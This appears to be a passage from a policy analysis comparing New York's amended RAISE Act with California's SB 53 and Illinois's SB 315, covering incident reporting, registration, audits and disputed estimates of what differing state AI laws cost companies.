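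New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which looks like its clearest success in the negotiation and features prominently in Hochul's announcement. But the amendment also replaced the June bill's definition of an incident with California's, which covers far fewer events. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the June bill would have required the developer to report the theft within 72 hours, provided the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law doesn't require a report, because the theft alone isn't a critical safety incident. The June definition also included the critical failure of a developer's technical controls and a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, both subject to the same test. The events no longer covered include most of the warnings that might come before a disaster.

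The change from spending to revenue matters most for companies with large investments and few sales. A new lab that has spent $300 million on training but has no revenue would have been subject to every duty in the June bill. Under the amended law, it only has to publish the basic transparency report and report critical incidents, and it faces no civil penalty if it fails to, because New York copied California's limit on who can be fined. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* agrees that the amendment narrows the group of companies with the heaviest duties. The smaller companies the law covers have much lighter duties.

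A weak form of the release bar remains through the framework. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of danger and then releases one, it has violated the framework, and the state can seek a penalty. But the developer decides whether to make that promise, and it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A developer that never made such a promise may release a model it has assessed as dangerous, as long as it describes the assessment accurately.

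California's text is stricter than the June bill in some ways. It lowers the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 victims to just over 50, and it covers models that evade human control. Under the June bill, harm done by another person was attributed to the developer only if, among other conditions, the developer could reasonably have prevented it. The amended law requires only that the model would contribute materially to the harm. Its honesty rule is also broader. The June bill prohibited knowingly false or misleading statements in or about the documents it required, while the amended law prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

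These broader definitions have less effect than they would have had in the original June bill, where a wider definition of critical harm would have expanded the set of models a company could not release. In the amended law, the definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what companies must write about.

### What New York kept beyond California

New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's 15 days and can also start earlier. It runs from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait to finish its investigation before reporting. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. New York should therefore get the first report of any event that both laws cover.

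New York also created an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The department regulates the state's banks and insurers, and Cooley notes that it already handles reports of cyber incidents. The new office can adopt rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The statute's examples include requiring information after an incident and having companies send their frameworks to the office.

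No California agency has a similar power. The state's Department of Technology reviews the law's main definitions each year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. This difference could become more important, because New York's rules could diverge from California's even if the text of New York's law stayed the same. But the New York office's express authority to add duties covers only reporting and publication, and would be hard to read as allowing a new ban on releasing models.

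California has no counterpart to New York's registration requirement either. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. In the statement, a privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5 percent or held one in the past five years, while a publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 percent or more. The company must also name three people the state can contact. The office has no power to refuse a company because its models are unsafe.

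The fine for not registering is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company required to file. A company may risk more than that, because the attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer fails to submit a document the act requires, and a disclosure statement appears to be such a document. The daily fine is added to any other penalty.

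A smaller addition is that New York's office must agree if a developer wants to replace the three-month schedule for summaries of risk from internal use with another reasonable one. In California the developer only has to inform the state. New York also asks for a framework that describes "in detail" how the company "handles" its risks, where California asks how it "approaches" them. Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference, and since the ten topics are the same, a developer could presumably publish one framework for both states.

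The largest gap on New York's side is the lack of whistleblower protections. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so many of the people who assess risk at those companies can rely on California's law, while their colleagues in New York have to rely on general employment law. Another gap is the lack of injunctions, which the June bill allowed but the amendment left out. Gluck's chart mistakenly lists them among the attorney general's powers under the amended act. The act now provides only for money penalties, although it leaves the state's powers under other laws intact.

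New York also limited its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such clause. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests the limit could make RAISE more likely to survive a challenge under the dormant commerce clause. In practice, the limit excludes few companies, because a chatbot available nationwide also operates in New York.

### How the result was judged

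Hochul said the law built on California's framework and created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Gounardes called the law "an enormous win". Bores claimed that New York now had the strongest AI transparency law in the country and that it went beyond SB 53 "in significant ways".

In December 2025, Bores had a reasonable case that New York's law went further than California's. It sets a shorter deadline, requires ownership disclosures and authorizes new reporting rules, although California does more to help whistleblowers. But he was comparing the law with California's rather than with the bill he had sponsored, which regulated what companies could do with a dangerous model as well as what they had to disclose. The sponsors celebrated a law that lacked the bill's central prohibition, probably because they thought the alternatives were a veto or a plain copy of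 SB 53.

The tech industry's public response was mild. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies in New York, thanked Hochul for her leadership and said that aligning the act with California's law was "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" while there was no federal law. This is some evidence that companies that object to a patchwork do value matching laws, but it is weak because the alignment also removed the release bar and cut the largest fines by 90 percent, and Tech:NYC could have welcomed either change.

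Lawyers who advise AI companies disagreed about how closely the laws match. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, concludes that New York established "another unique state standard", citing the 72-hour deadline in particular. Cooley thinks developers can use a single compliance program for both states if they allow for the differences. By November, Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) was describing the laws of California, New York and Illinois together as a "de facto national standard" for safety and incident reporting.

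Wiley's phrase accurately describes the paperwork but is misleading about the rest of the law. The two states now agree on which models and companies to regulate, what counts as a catastrophe and what a framework must cover. They differ on how soon and to whom a company must report an incident, and on what it must file about itself. A developer therefore has to work out the difficult questions only once, but must follow two sets of procedures.

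### Registration since November 2026

On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced the first full-time employee of New York's AI oversight office, Marc Gilman, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Gilman became deputy director for the RAISE Act at what is now the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Staff from the Department of Financial Services were already working on the law, and more full-time employees would follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state had budgeted $10.4 million for staff and computer systems, according to Finance.ua's Ukrainian report *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*.

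The registration portal opened on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have until January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect, to register. Registration isn't required before then, so the number of early registrations would reveal little about compliance. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that file. No company was publicly known to have filed by early December.

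National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the department wants summaries of internal-use risks within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. If reporting starts with the first quarter of 2027, the first summaries would be due by April 30. A spokesperson declined to give details on how the state will treat companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

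Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17. According to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight*, the unit will lead enforcement of RAISE and also police chatbot operators and other businesses. Crowell & Moring notes that her office has encouraged people who work in AI to file whistleblower complaints. These complaints may provide some of the information that SB 53's whistleblower protections are meant to draw out, but New York employees who file them will not have those protections.

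Hochul has also begun to add oversight that California's law lacks. On the day the portal opened, she launched a research center at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute, but that the center can study only what companies make public. RAISE gives it no right to examine an unreleased model. The center could still find that a company's published claims about a released model are wrong, which the state could not easily establish from the company's reports alone.

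In September Hochul said she would look for ways to build on RAISE, and that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". SB 53 has no such requirement, though SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

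## How much the differences between state laws cost

Trade groups and think tanks have published several estimates of what regulation costs, some in the hundreds of billions of dollars, although a state senator complained in an article published by the New York State Senate that opponents of state AI laws "don't even bother to estimate" it. Most of these estimates measure the cost of having rules at all, whereas the patchwork objection is about the extra cost of rules that differ.

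The extra cost of differing state laws is the gap between what companies spend to obey several state laws and what they would spend to obey one equally strict national law. Its size depends mostly on how much of the work done for one state also serves the others. As a hypothetical example, suppose obeying one state's law costs 100 units. If 80 of those units go to work that serves every state, such as testing the product, each further law adds only 20, and three laws cost 140 in total. If only 20 units carry over, each further law adds 80, and the total is 260.

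| Units that serve every state (illustrative) | One law | Three laws | Twelve laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 120 | 210 |
| 80 | 100 | 140 | 320 |
| 50 | 100 | 200 | 650 |
| 20 | 100 | 260 | 980 |

One national law would cost 100 in every row. The size of the shared part can matter more than the number of laws. For example, twelve laws that share 90 units cost less than three laws that share 20. An estimate that ignores the shared part cannot measure what the differences cost.

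### CCIA's $600 billion

In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the group's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

About $39 billion of the total is a saving on federal contracts. Wagener expected the government to spend $1.3 trillion over ten years on consultants, lawyers and other professional services. He assumed, without giving evidence, that uniform rules would raise these firms' use of AI by 20 percent. CCIA's own research had found that AI makes workers who use it 15 percent more productive, so he multiplied the two percentages and got a 3 percent saving.

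The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener started from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will make the economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035. He labeled the larger economy "GDP With Federal Preemption" and compared it with a baseline that lacked the extra growth. Then he assumed the government would collect 17.3 percent of the difference, its historical share of GDP. The calculation therefore credits preemption with all the growth in the forecast, as if AI would add nothing to the economy by 2035 while state laws remained. In his explanation, Wagener was more cautious, writing that without preemption "most" of the benefits would probably arrive after the ten-year period.

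Penn Wharton's forecast does not depend on preemption. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers based their timeline on how quickly people adopted earlier technologies such as the commercial web and cloud computing. They estimated that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, though they considered it too early to project the effect on the budget. CCIA thus expects more money from removing state AI laws than Penn Wharton expects from generative AI itself. Timing probably explains part of the gap, since Wagener spread the growth evenly over the decade, while Penn Wharton expected the strongest boost in the early 2030s.

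A more consistent calculation would give a much smaller number, though it would still rest on Wagener's unsupported assumption that preemption would raise contractors' AI use by 20 percent. If preemption raised AI use by that much across the whole economy, and the economic gain rose in proportion, preemption would account for a sixth of the gain, and the added revenue would be about $94 billion.

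The effect of growth on tax revenue is also uncertain. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a Yale model in which a slow AI boost to growth leaves federal revenue in 2030 almost unchanged, while rapid growth adds $216 billion. Wagener's table lists $47 billion for 2030.

His estimate is also sensitive to his inputs. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025), he had put the benefit at up to $269 billion. He used a higher figure there for AI's effect on productivity, which raised the contract savings to $65 billion. But he counted the same $120 billion of extra output every year, while in the November version he let the yearly gain grow to about $660 billion.

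Neither version separates the cost of differences between state laws from the cost of regulation itself. Wagener blamed slower adoption on inconsistent rules and on "unduly high regulatory burdens in particular states", and preemption would remove both.

### Projections from Colorado's 2024 act

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce built its national projection on a study of Colorado by the Common Sense Institute, a research group that favors free enterprise. In *Unintended Costs*, Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) used REMI, a commercial economic model, to estimate the effects of a 1 percent rise in production costs in six industries, including finance, health care and insurance. The model projected about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030 and a loss of more than $4 billion in state GDP. They chose 1 percent to illustrate that even a small burden could do serious damage, and did not measure what Colorado's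 act would cost a bank or a hospital. When they modeled only the work of complying with the act in personnel decisions, the projected losses fell to 1,480 jobs and $171 million.

Crenshaw and Richards (2025) applied this approach to the whole country for the Chamber. They took a 1 percent fall in productivity from the Colorado study and calculated that it could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs and reduce GDP by up to $53.7 billion by 2030. In a separate calculation, they assumed that Colorado's requirements would slow small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17 percent, and estimated that this could eliminate 92,000 jobs. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, estimated the cost of comparable rules in Florida at $38 billion.

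Crenshaw and Richards applied one state's requirements to every state, so their figures do not measure the effects of differences between state laws. The figures support an argument against strict rules, but that argument is incomplete because the Colorado study mostly left out the effects on consumers, including any benefit from less discrimination.

Young and colleagues also cited research that found monthly venture deals fell by 17 to 26 percent after the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect. But one of the GDPR's main purposes was to replace differing national laws with a common one, so any drop in investment it caused would be evidence that a uniform rule can be expensive.

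The Colorado projections cannot be checked against actual results because the act never took effect. Some opponents say it did damage anyway by driving companies out of the state. *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), a Colorado Sun opinion article that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce republished, cites a report from the chamber's foundation that the act helped start a "tech-exodus". The article also warns that 30,000 jobs are at risk. That figure matches Young and colleagues' projection for the technology sector and is not a count of jobs that left the state.

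Moving would have done little to help a company that kept its Colorado customers, since the act covered anyone doing business in the state. Some companies may still have left because they disliked the state's approach or expected more regulation. Colorado would lose those jobs, but when a job moves from Denver to Austin, the country loses only the cost of the move. Aylo's withdrawals are better documented, but it left to avoid age checks, not because state laws differed.

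### The trillion-dollar privacy estimate

Estimates of the national cost of differing state laws predate the AI dispute. Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022) estimated in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* that fifty state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over a decade. They worked for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wanted a federal privacy law to preempt state laws.

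The researchers tried to isolate the cost that one state's law imposes on businesses elsewhere. They counted the privacy restrictions in each state, then added every other state's restrictions, weighted by that state's share of the country's data-related business. They multiplied the result by a measure of how heavily each industry relies on software and compared these scores with industry earnings. Each additional point was associated with earnings about 0.39 percent lower. They then used that percentage to estimate the losses if all fifty states passed privacy laws of high, medium or low strictness.

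The method does not account for overlap between state laws. If Ohio and Michigan pass identical laws, a company in Indiana gets the full weighted score for both, as it would if the laws had nothing in common. Fifty copies of one privacy law would therefore produce the same trillion-dollar cost estimate as fifty different laws with the same number of restrictions. In terms of the illustrative table above, Castro and colleagues assumed that the shared part was zero. They also gave other states' laws a weight and applied one percentage to the combined score instead of estimating the effect of those laws separately, so the size of the out-of-state cost depends largely on the weights they chose.

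Their check on the model is also weak. The model put the in-state cost of California's privacy act at $46 billion a year, and they were reassured that this was close to an official estimate of $55 billion, which they described as annual. But *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the $55 billion as California's estimate of the initial cost of compliance. An estimate of a mostly one-time cost gives little support to an estimate of a similar cost every year.

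ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) presented the trillion dollars as the extra cost of state laws over a single federal law. That comparison holds only if the federal law costs no more than the in-state portion of the state laws' costs, and the federal law's cost depends on how strict Congress makes it.

Privacy laws show how much state laws can overlap. By January 2026, 20 states had comprehensive privacy laws, and Crenshaw (2026) of the Chamber acknowledged that most of them followed Virginia's approach, with California and Maryland among the stricter outliers. *Beyond GDPR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces what these laws require in a privacy policy to 22 disclosure duties, of which five apply generally and 17 depend on what a company does with the data. A company can often meet such duties in a single document, though this is weaker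 evidence about duties that require it to change its product.

Chen and colleagues then used a language model to check 4,116 privacy policies from augmented-reality apps. Almost 45 percent of the policies lacked more than eight of the disclosures the researchers looked for. Some of the developers may be exempt because they are small, and an automated audit will make some mistakes, but the result suggests that many companies skip some of the work that cost estimates assume. If so, they spend less than estimated but carry a legal risk that the estimates leave out.

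### Official figures

Government estimates are less dramatic, and they usually measure something different. A state fiscal note, which legislators receive with a bill, covers the state's own budget. The Colorado General Assembly's (2024) note on Colorado's act, for example, discusses revenue from civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The James Madison Institute estimates that running the act costs taxpayers $5 million a year, not counting any cost to businesses.

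California has the most detailed official cost figures for businesses. It commissioned economists to assess new rules under its privacy act, including rules on automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an analysis for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), reports their results.

| Requirement | First-year work per business | First-year cost per business | First-year cost, all businesses | Later cost per year, all businesses |
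|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | 120 hours | $6,768 | $207 million | $31–62 million |
| Automated decisions: notices, opt-outs | 240–360 hours | $21,874–32,810 | $835 million | $125–250 million |
| Cybersecurity | not given | not given | $2.0 billion | $308–615 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | not given | not given | $369 million | none |

These figures cover the cost of one state's rules. They are not direct evidence of whether a company that has done the work for California would have to repeat it elsewhere. Also, most of the first-year cost is for cybersecurity, which has little to do with the dispute over AI laws.

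Crenshaw and Richards cite a related cost figure, nearly $16,000 a year for a small California business, but exaggerate how widely it applies. They combine the AI rules with the privacy and cybersecurity rules, suggest that 29.2 million small businesses in other states would also face significant costs, and give the example of a coffee shop owner who hesitates to expand across state lines. But California's economists counted only 52,326 businesses covered by the privacy act. Castro and colleagues describe the original act as covering companies with more than $25 million in revenue or a substantial trade in personal data, and few coffee shops meet either condition.

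For frontier developers, the closest official figure comes from a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden. The Commerce Department expected the rule to take up to 15 companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. That averages 333 hours each if all 15 had to report, or 1,000 if only five did. CCIA and the Chamber told the department that the total was much too low.

They may be right, since officials often base such estimates on personal judgment. Rinehart cites a 2018 federal review that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. He tried to do better by asking three chatbots to act as compliance officers. Their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the federal rule and from 80 to 730 hours for California's rules on automated decisions. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* used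 four language models in the same way and arrived at $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade for another California bill. Rinehart thinks that official estimates are probably too low, and he offers the chatbots' answers as a rough check. But a chatbot's guess about a company's workload is not independent evidence, and the wide ranges suggest that the models' guesses are unreliable.

### A frontier developer and a hiring-software firm

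Two invented companies show how much the answer depends on which laws a company faces.

The first company trains frontier models, has $500 million in annual revenue, and is subject to the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The expensive work is assessing its models for catastrophic risk and deciding how to respond. It does this once, because it has one set of models and the three laws use closely matching definitions. It can write a single safety framework with the detail New York requires and publish it for all three states. It can prepare every incident report within New York's 72-hour deadline and reuse the facts for the other states. It can also use the whistleblower procedure that California requires in all its offices.

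Some work remains separate, such as sending documents to different agencies and registering in New York. If 90 of every 100 units of work done for one law carry over to each of the others, complying with all three costs 120 units, against 100 for a single law. The outside audits that Illinois requires from 2028 will add more, but that cost comes from the law's strictness, not from differences between states, because a federal law that required audits would add it too.

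The federal estimate of 333 hours gives a rough idea of scale. If the company reported to each of the three states separately and reused none of its work, it would spend about 1,000 hours, or half of one employee's working year. At $100.61 an hour, the rate California's economists assumed for lawyers, that would cost around $100,000, or 0.02 percent of the company's revenue. The highest estimate Rinehart mentions for the federal rule is $815,500 a year, from the head of a payments company. Three times that amount would be about half of 1 percent of this company's revenue. New York's charge for its oversight office could cost more than the paperwork. If ten developers divided the office's $10.4 million budget equally, each would pay just over $1 million. On these numbers, the differences between the three laws are an inconvenience to a large developer.

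The second company has 20 employees, $3 million in revenue and one product, which screens job applicants for employers in twelve states. Suppose, as a worst case, that each state has its own law on hiring software. The company could use the same bias testing and documentation for most of them. Less of the legal work carries over, because the company has to find out for each state how much the software must influence a decision for the law to apply, what notice applicants must get, and who is liable if something goes wrong. If half the cost of complying with one law carries over to each of the others, the twelve laws cost 650 units, compared with 100 for a single law. If only four of the twelve states have such a law, the total is 250.

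According to California's figures, building the notices and opt-outs would take up to 360 programmer hours, or $32,810, about 1 percent of the company's revenue. California's rules might not cover so small a company directly. The company would pay that amount only once if it could reuse the code in every state, but twelve separate builds would cost almost $394,000, or 13 percent of revenue. The actual software cost is likely to be much nearer the low end, because a programmer can add a setting for each state. Rinehart notes that bills in Colorado and Connecticut contained provisions like California's, which would also keep the cost down. But he points out that small businesses often have to hire contractors, and at the $395 hourly rate he found, even a single build would cost $142,200.

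The company could avoid some of the legal work by following the strictest rule everywhere, but this would be harder for it than for the frontier developer. Publishing a safety framework does no harm in a state that doesn't require one, whereas hiring software that lets every applicant opt out of automated screening is a different product, and an employer in a state without that rule might buy from a competitor instead. Those lost sales would be a cost of the differences between state laws that isn't included in a count of compliance hours. The company could instead maintain different settings and explain them to customers, but with 20 people it may not have time for that either.

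### AI tools that do the compliance work

These costs may fall as AI takes over some of the compliance work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI agents will be able to follow changes in the law, turn legal requirements into internal procedures, file transparency reports and correspond with regulators. Ohm (2025) similarly writes of the "vanishing costs" of compliance in *Toward Compliance Zero*. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that mostly manual compliance methods will become unsustainable as AI systems grow more complex.

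This matters especially for the patchwork objection because the work created by differences between state laws is largely reading, comparing and rewriting documents. An AI tool could compare twelve statutes, identify which apply to the hiring-software firm and draft a notice for each. The remaining costs would come mostly from what the rules require. The Institute for Law & AI's paper gives examples that automation would not remove, such as testing that requires human participants, physical security for a data center, and a mandatory six-month wait before a developer may distribute a model. A national law with the same requirements would impose those costs too. Automation should therefore reduce the cost of differences between state laws faster than the cost of regulation as a whole.

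Chen and colleagues used a language model to check thousands of policies against duties drawn from 20 state laws, which suggests that some of this is already practical. The policies' poor results also suggest that companies won't necessarily use such tools just because they exist. A small firm that uses one must still decide whether to trust it, because the firm pays the penalty if the tool is wrong about a statute. No tool can make a company compliant with two laws that contradict each other.

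The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* accepts that nobody knows how quickly compliance costs will fall and that difficult trade-offs remain for now. The institute's longer paper suggests that legislators add an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until software can handle compliance cheaply. Under its sample clause, a regulator would first have to find a generally available tool that can tell whether a model is covered, with error rates of no more than 1 percent and a price of no more than $10,000 per evaluation.

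Such a clause would protect small companies in a way that revenue thresholds do not, because it limits the cost for everyone the law covers. The paper acknowledges the drawback that dangerous capabilities could arrive before the tool does. States would also need to accept the same tools, or companies would have a new set of differences to manage.

### What data would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be companies' own records of the hours and money they spend on each state's law, showing which work they reused. Neither CCIA's estimate nor the Chamber's uses such records, although both groups' members are well placed to supply them.

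When New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, large frontier developers will have been complying with California's SB 53 for a year. The additional money they spend to comply with New York's law will be close to a direct measure of the cost of a second frontier law. Outsiders can check part of this cost by comparing the frameworks that each developer publishes for the two states. If the documents are identical, nearly all of the work required to meet that duty is shared.

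Colorado's new law, which starts in the same month, offers the best opportunity to measure the cost to small companies. Some sellers of hiring software will already have adapted to Connecticut's employment rules and could report how much of that work they had to repeat for Colorado. The Chamber's surveys do not include this information. Crenshaw and Richards report that a third of small-business owners would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like those of Colorado and California, but the question was about a hypothetical burden and did not separate the effect of strict rules from the effect of differences between states. A better survey would ask a random sample of firms how many hours they had spent on each state's law, how much they had paid outside lawyers, and whether they had withheld a product from any state because its rules differed from those elsewhere.

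If complying with a second state's law takes a tenth as much work as complying with the first, the industry's cost argument is weak for that kind of law. If the second, third and fourth laws each take more than half as much work as the first, the trade groups are right that the burden grows with almost every state that acts.

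## Whether alignment raises or lowers the common standard

Two states can align their laws by both adopting the stricter rule or both adopting the weaker one. Companies avoid about the same amount of duplicated work either way, so the cost evidence can't show whether alignment strengthens or weakens regulation.

States can use a shared text as a base and add to it. Once large developers comply with California's SB 53, a second state can copy the law at little extra cost to those developers and add a duty or two. The bill's sponsor has to defend only the additions, because the rest is already law in California. A third state can then copy the expanded version.

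A shared text can also limit what later bills require. Once industry has accepted one version, companies can object that any stricter bill would start a new patchwork, and a governor who dislikes a strong bill can offer the milder text instead. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI bills by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggests that SB 53 had such a "lock-in effect" on bills in New York and Massachusetts.

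New York's rewrite of the RAISE Act, which removed the ban on dangerous releases, is the best evidence that alignment limits how strict state laws can be. The best evidence that it gives states a base to build on comes from Illinois.

### What Illinois took from California and New York

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The enacted text repeats SB 53's main definitions almost word for word. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds, three routes to a catastrophic risk and four kinds of critical safety incident. Large developers must publish a framework on the same ten topics, and every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model.

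Where California and New York differ, Illinois legislators usually chose the stricter version.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Same as New York |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes, with an anonymous channel at large developers | None | Same as California, plus use of a state hotline |
| Largest penalties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York |
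| Disclosure of owners | None | At least every two years | Every year |
| State power to add reporting duties | None | Yes | None stated |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

(CSIS gives Illinois a typical reporting deadline of 15 days, but the act says 72 hours.)

New York's law does not protect whistleblowers, but Illinois's does, because Illinois legislators copied from both New York's law and California's and could take the protections from California's. The main provision they did not copy was New York's new office with power to write further reporting rules. Illinois gives the work to its existing emergency management agency instead.

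Illinois SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives the date as January 1, 2028, but only the framework and audit duties begin then. The delay matters little for the framework, since California will already have required one for two years.

Illinois also copied California's narrow definition of an incident, which excludes the theft of a model's weights unless somebody is hurt. Three laws now share that definition, so a later state that wanted to widen it would have to depart from three laws instead of one.

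### What the auditors will check

The annual audit is the largest addition. A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor to check that it has complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier-model safety. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read the material on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied, where it has departed from the rules and why, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted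 copy.

Under SB 53 alone, a company promises in its framework to run certain tests before releasing a model, and outsiders mostly have to trust that it ran them. In Illinois, an auditor with access to the company's records will check. If the auditor finds that the company didn't run the tests, that is a violation, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first offense.

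But the auditor checks compliance rather than safety, so a company that promises little and keeps its promises can pass. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but names none for AI safety, and it sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Financial auditing has the same problem, but it also has established standards and a profession that can discipline its members.

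Two smaller additions strengthen the common text. Large developers must provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which will help researchers compare companies. The act lets developers comply through a federal rule, as California's does for incident reports, but only if that rule also requires independent audits.

The audits will have effects beyond Illinois because anyone can read a report on a company's website. With disclosure rules like this, the strictest state's law determines how much people across the country learn. One state can therefore raise the standard, while a company that wants to keep it low has to win in every state or in Congress. OpenAI seems to have accepted a combined standard. On the day the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit the laws of all three states, according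 to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as what "appears to be an intentionally coordinated set", in which California covers transparency, New York incident reporting and oversight, and Illinois audits. But it looks more like the states borrowed from each other than planned a division of labor. California's law already required incident reports, and New York's legislature passed its first version before California had enacted its law.

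Illinois legislators could also have used the common text to weaken developers' obligations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as SB 3444, would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Large developers already had to publish similar documents in California, so they could have gained this protection largely through work they were already doing.

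### Outside verification in California and Virginia

Audits are useful only if competent people do them. Two California measures of 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, address this concern. SB 813, on outside verifiers, began in 2025 as a plan for private bodies to certify AI systems, with some protection in court for developers that earned a certificate. AB 1405, on auditors, began as a plan to have AI auditors enroll with the state and to let the public report their misconduct.

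A state register of auditors would help answer the trade groups' complaint that Illinois requires a service nobody is certified to provide. Offering companies legal protection in return for certification is riskier. It could attract companies that no audit law covers, but if the verifier's standards are low, certified companies would gain a defense in court with little benefit to the public.

CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut have enacted versions of the independent verification model. Virginia's step was to study the model, which does not commit the state to anything but could give legislators elsewhere a different design to copy from Illinois's.

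California had not matched Illinois's requirement by late 2026. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight of AI developers, baseline safety standards, emergency state power to shut down AI systems, and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that he called his plan a template for federal law. California, which wrote the common text, may therefore adopt a requirement that Illinois added after borrowing that text.

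### What the frontier bills lost, and when

CSIS finds that frontier bills tend to lose their most controversial provisions and grow more alike as they advance. The dates of these changes help separate the effect of alignment from that of ordinary lobbying, because a bill can't have been weakened to match SB 53 before SB 53's text was settled.

| Provision | Before SB 53 became law in September 2025 | Afterward |
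|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Vetoed with SB 1047; dropped from RAISE and from SB 53 itself | Enacted in Illinois; in a Michigan bill |
| Bar on dangerous releases | Vetoed with SB 1047; in the RAISE bill New York's legislature passed | Removed from RAISE; not in Illinois's law |
| Power to shut models down | Vetoed with SB 1047 | Not in the newer bills; Newsom proposed a version in November 2026 |
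| 72-hour incident reports | Vetoed with SB 1047; in the RAISE bill New York's legislature passed | Kept in New York for fewer events; copied in Illinois |
| Whistleblower protections | Enacted in SB 53; dropped from RAISE | Enacted in Illinois |

Alignment cannot explain why both states dropped audit requirements early on. New York legislators removed them from RAISE before June 2025. California legislators added an audit duty to SB 53 that July, according to CSIS, and removed it before the final vote. They also dropped a provision under which the attorney general could have proposed extending the law to smaller developers. The common text was modest from the start because of decisions within each state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already observed that state bills shifted from liability toward transparency after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

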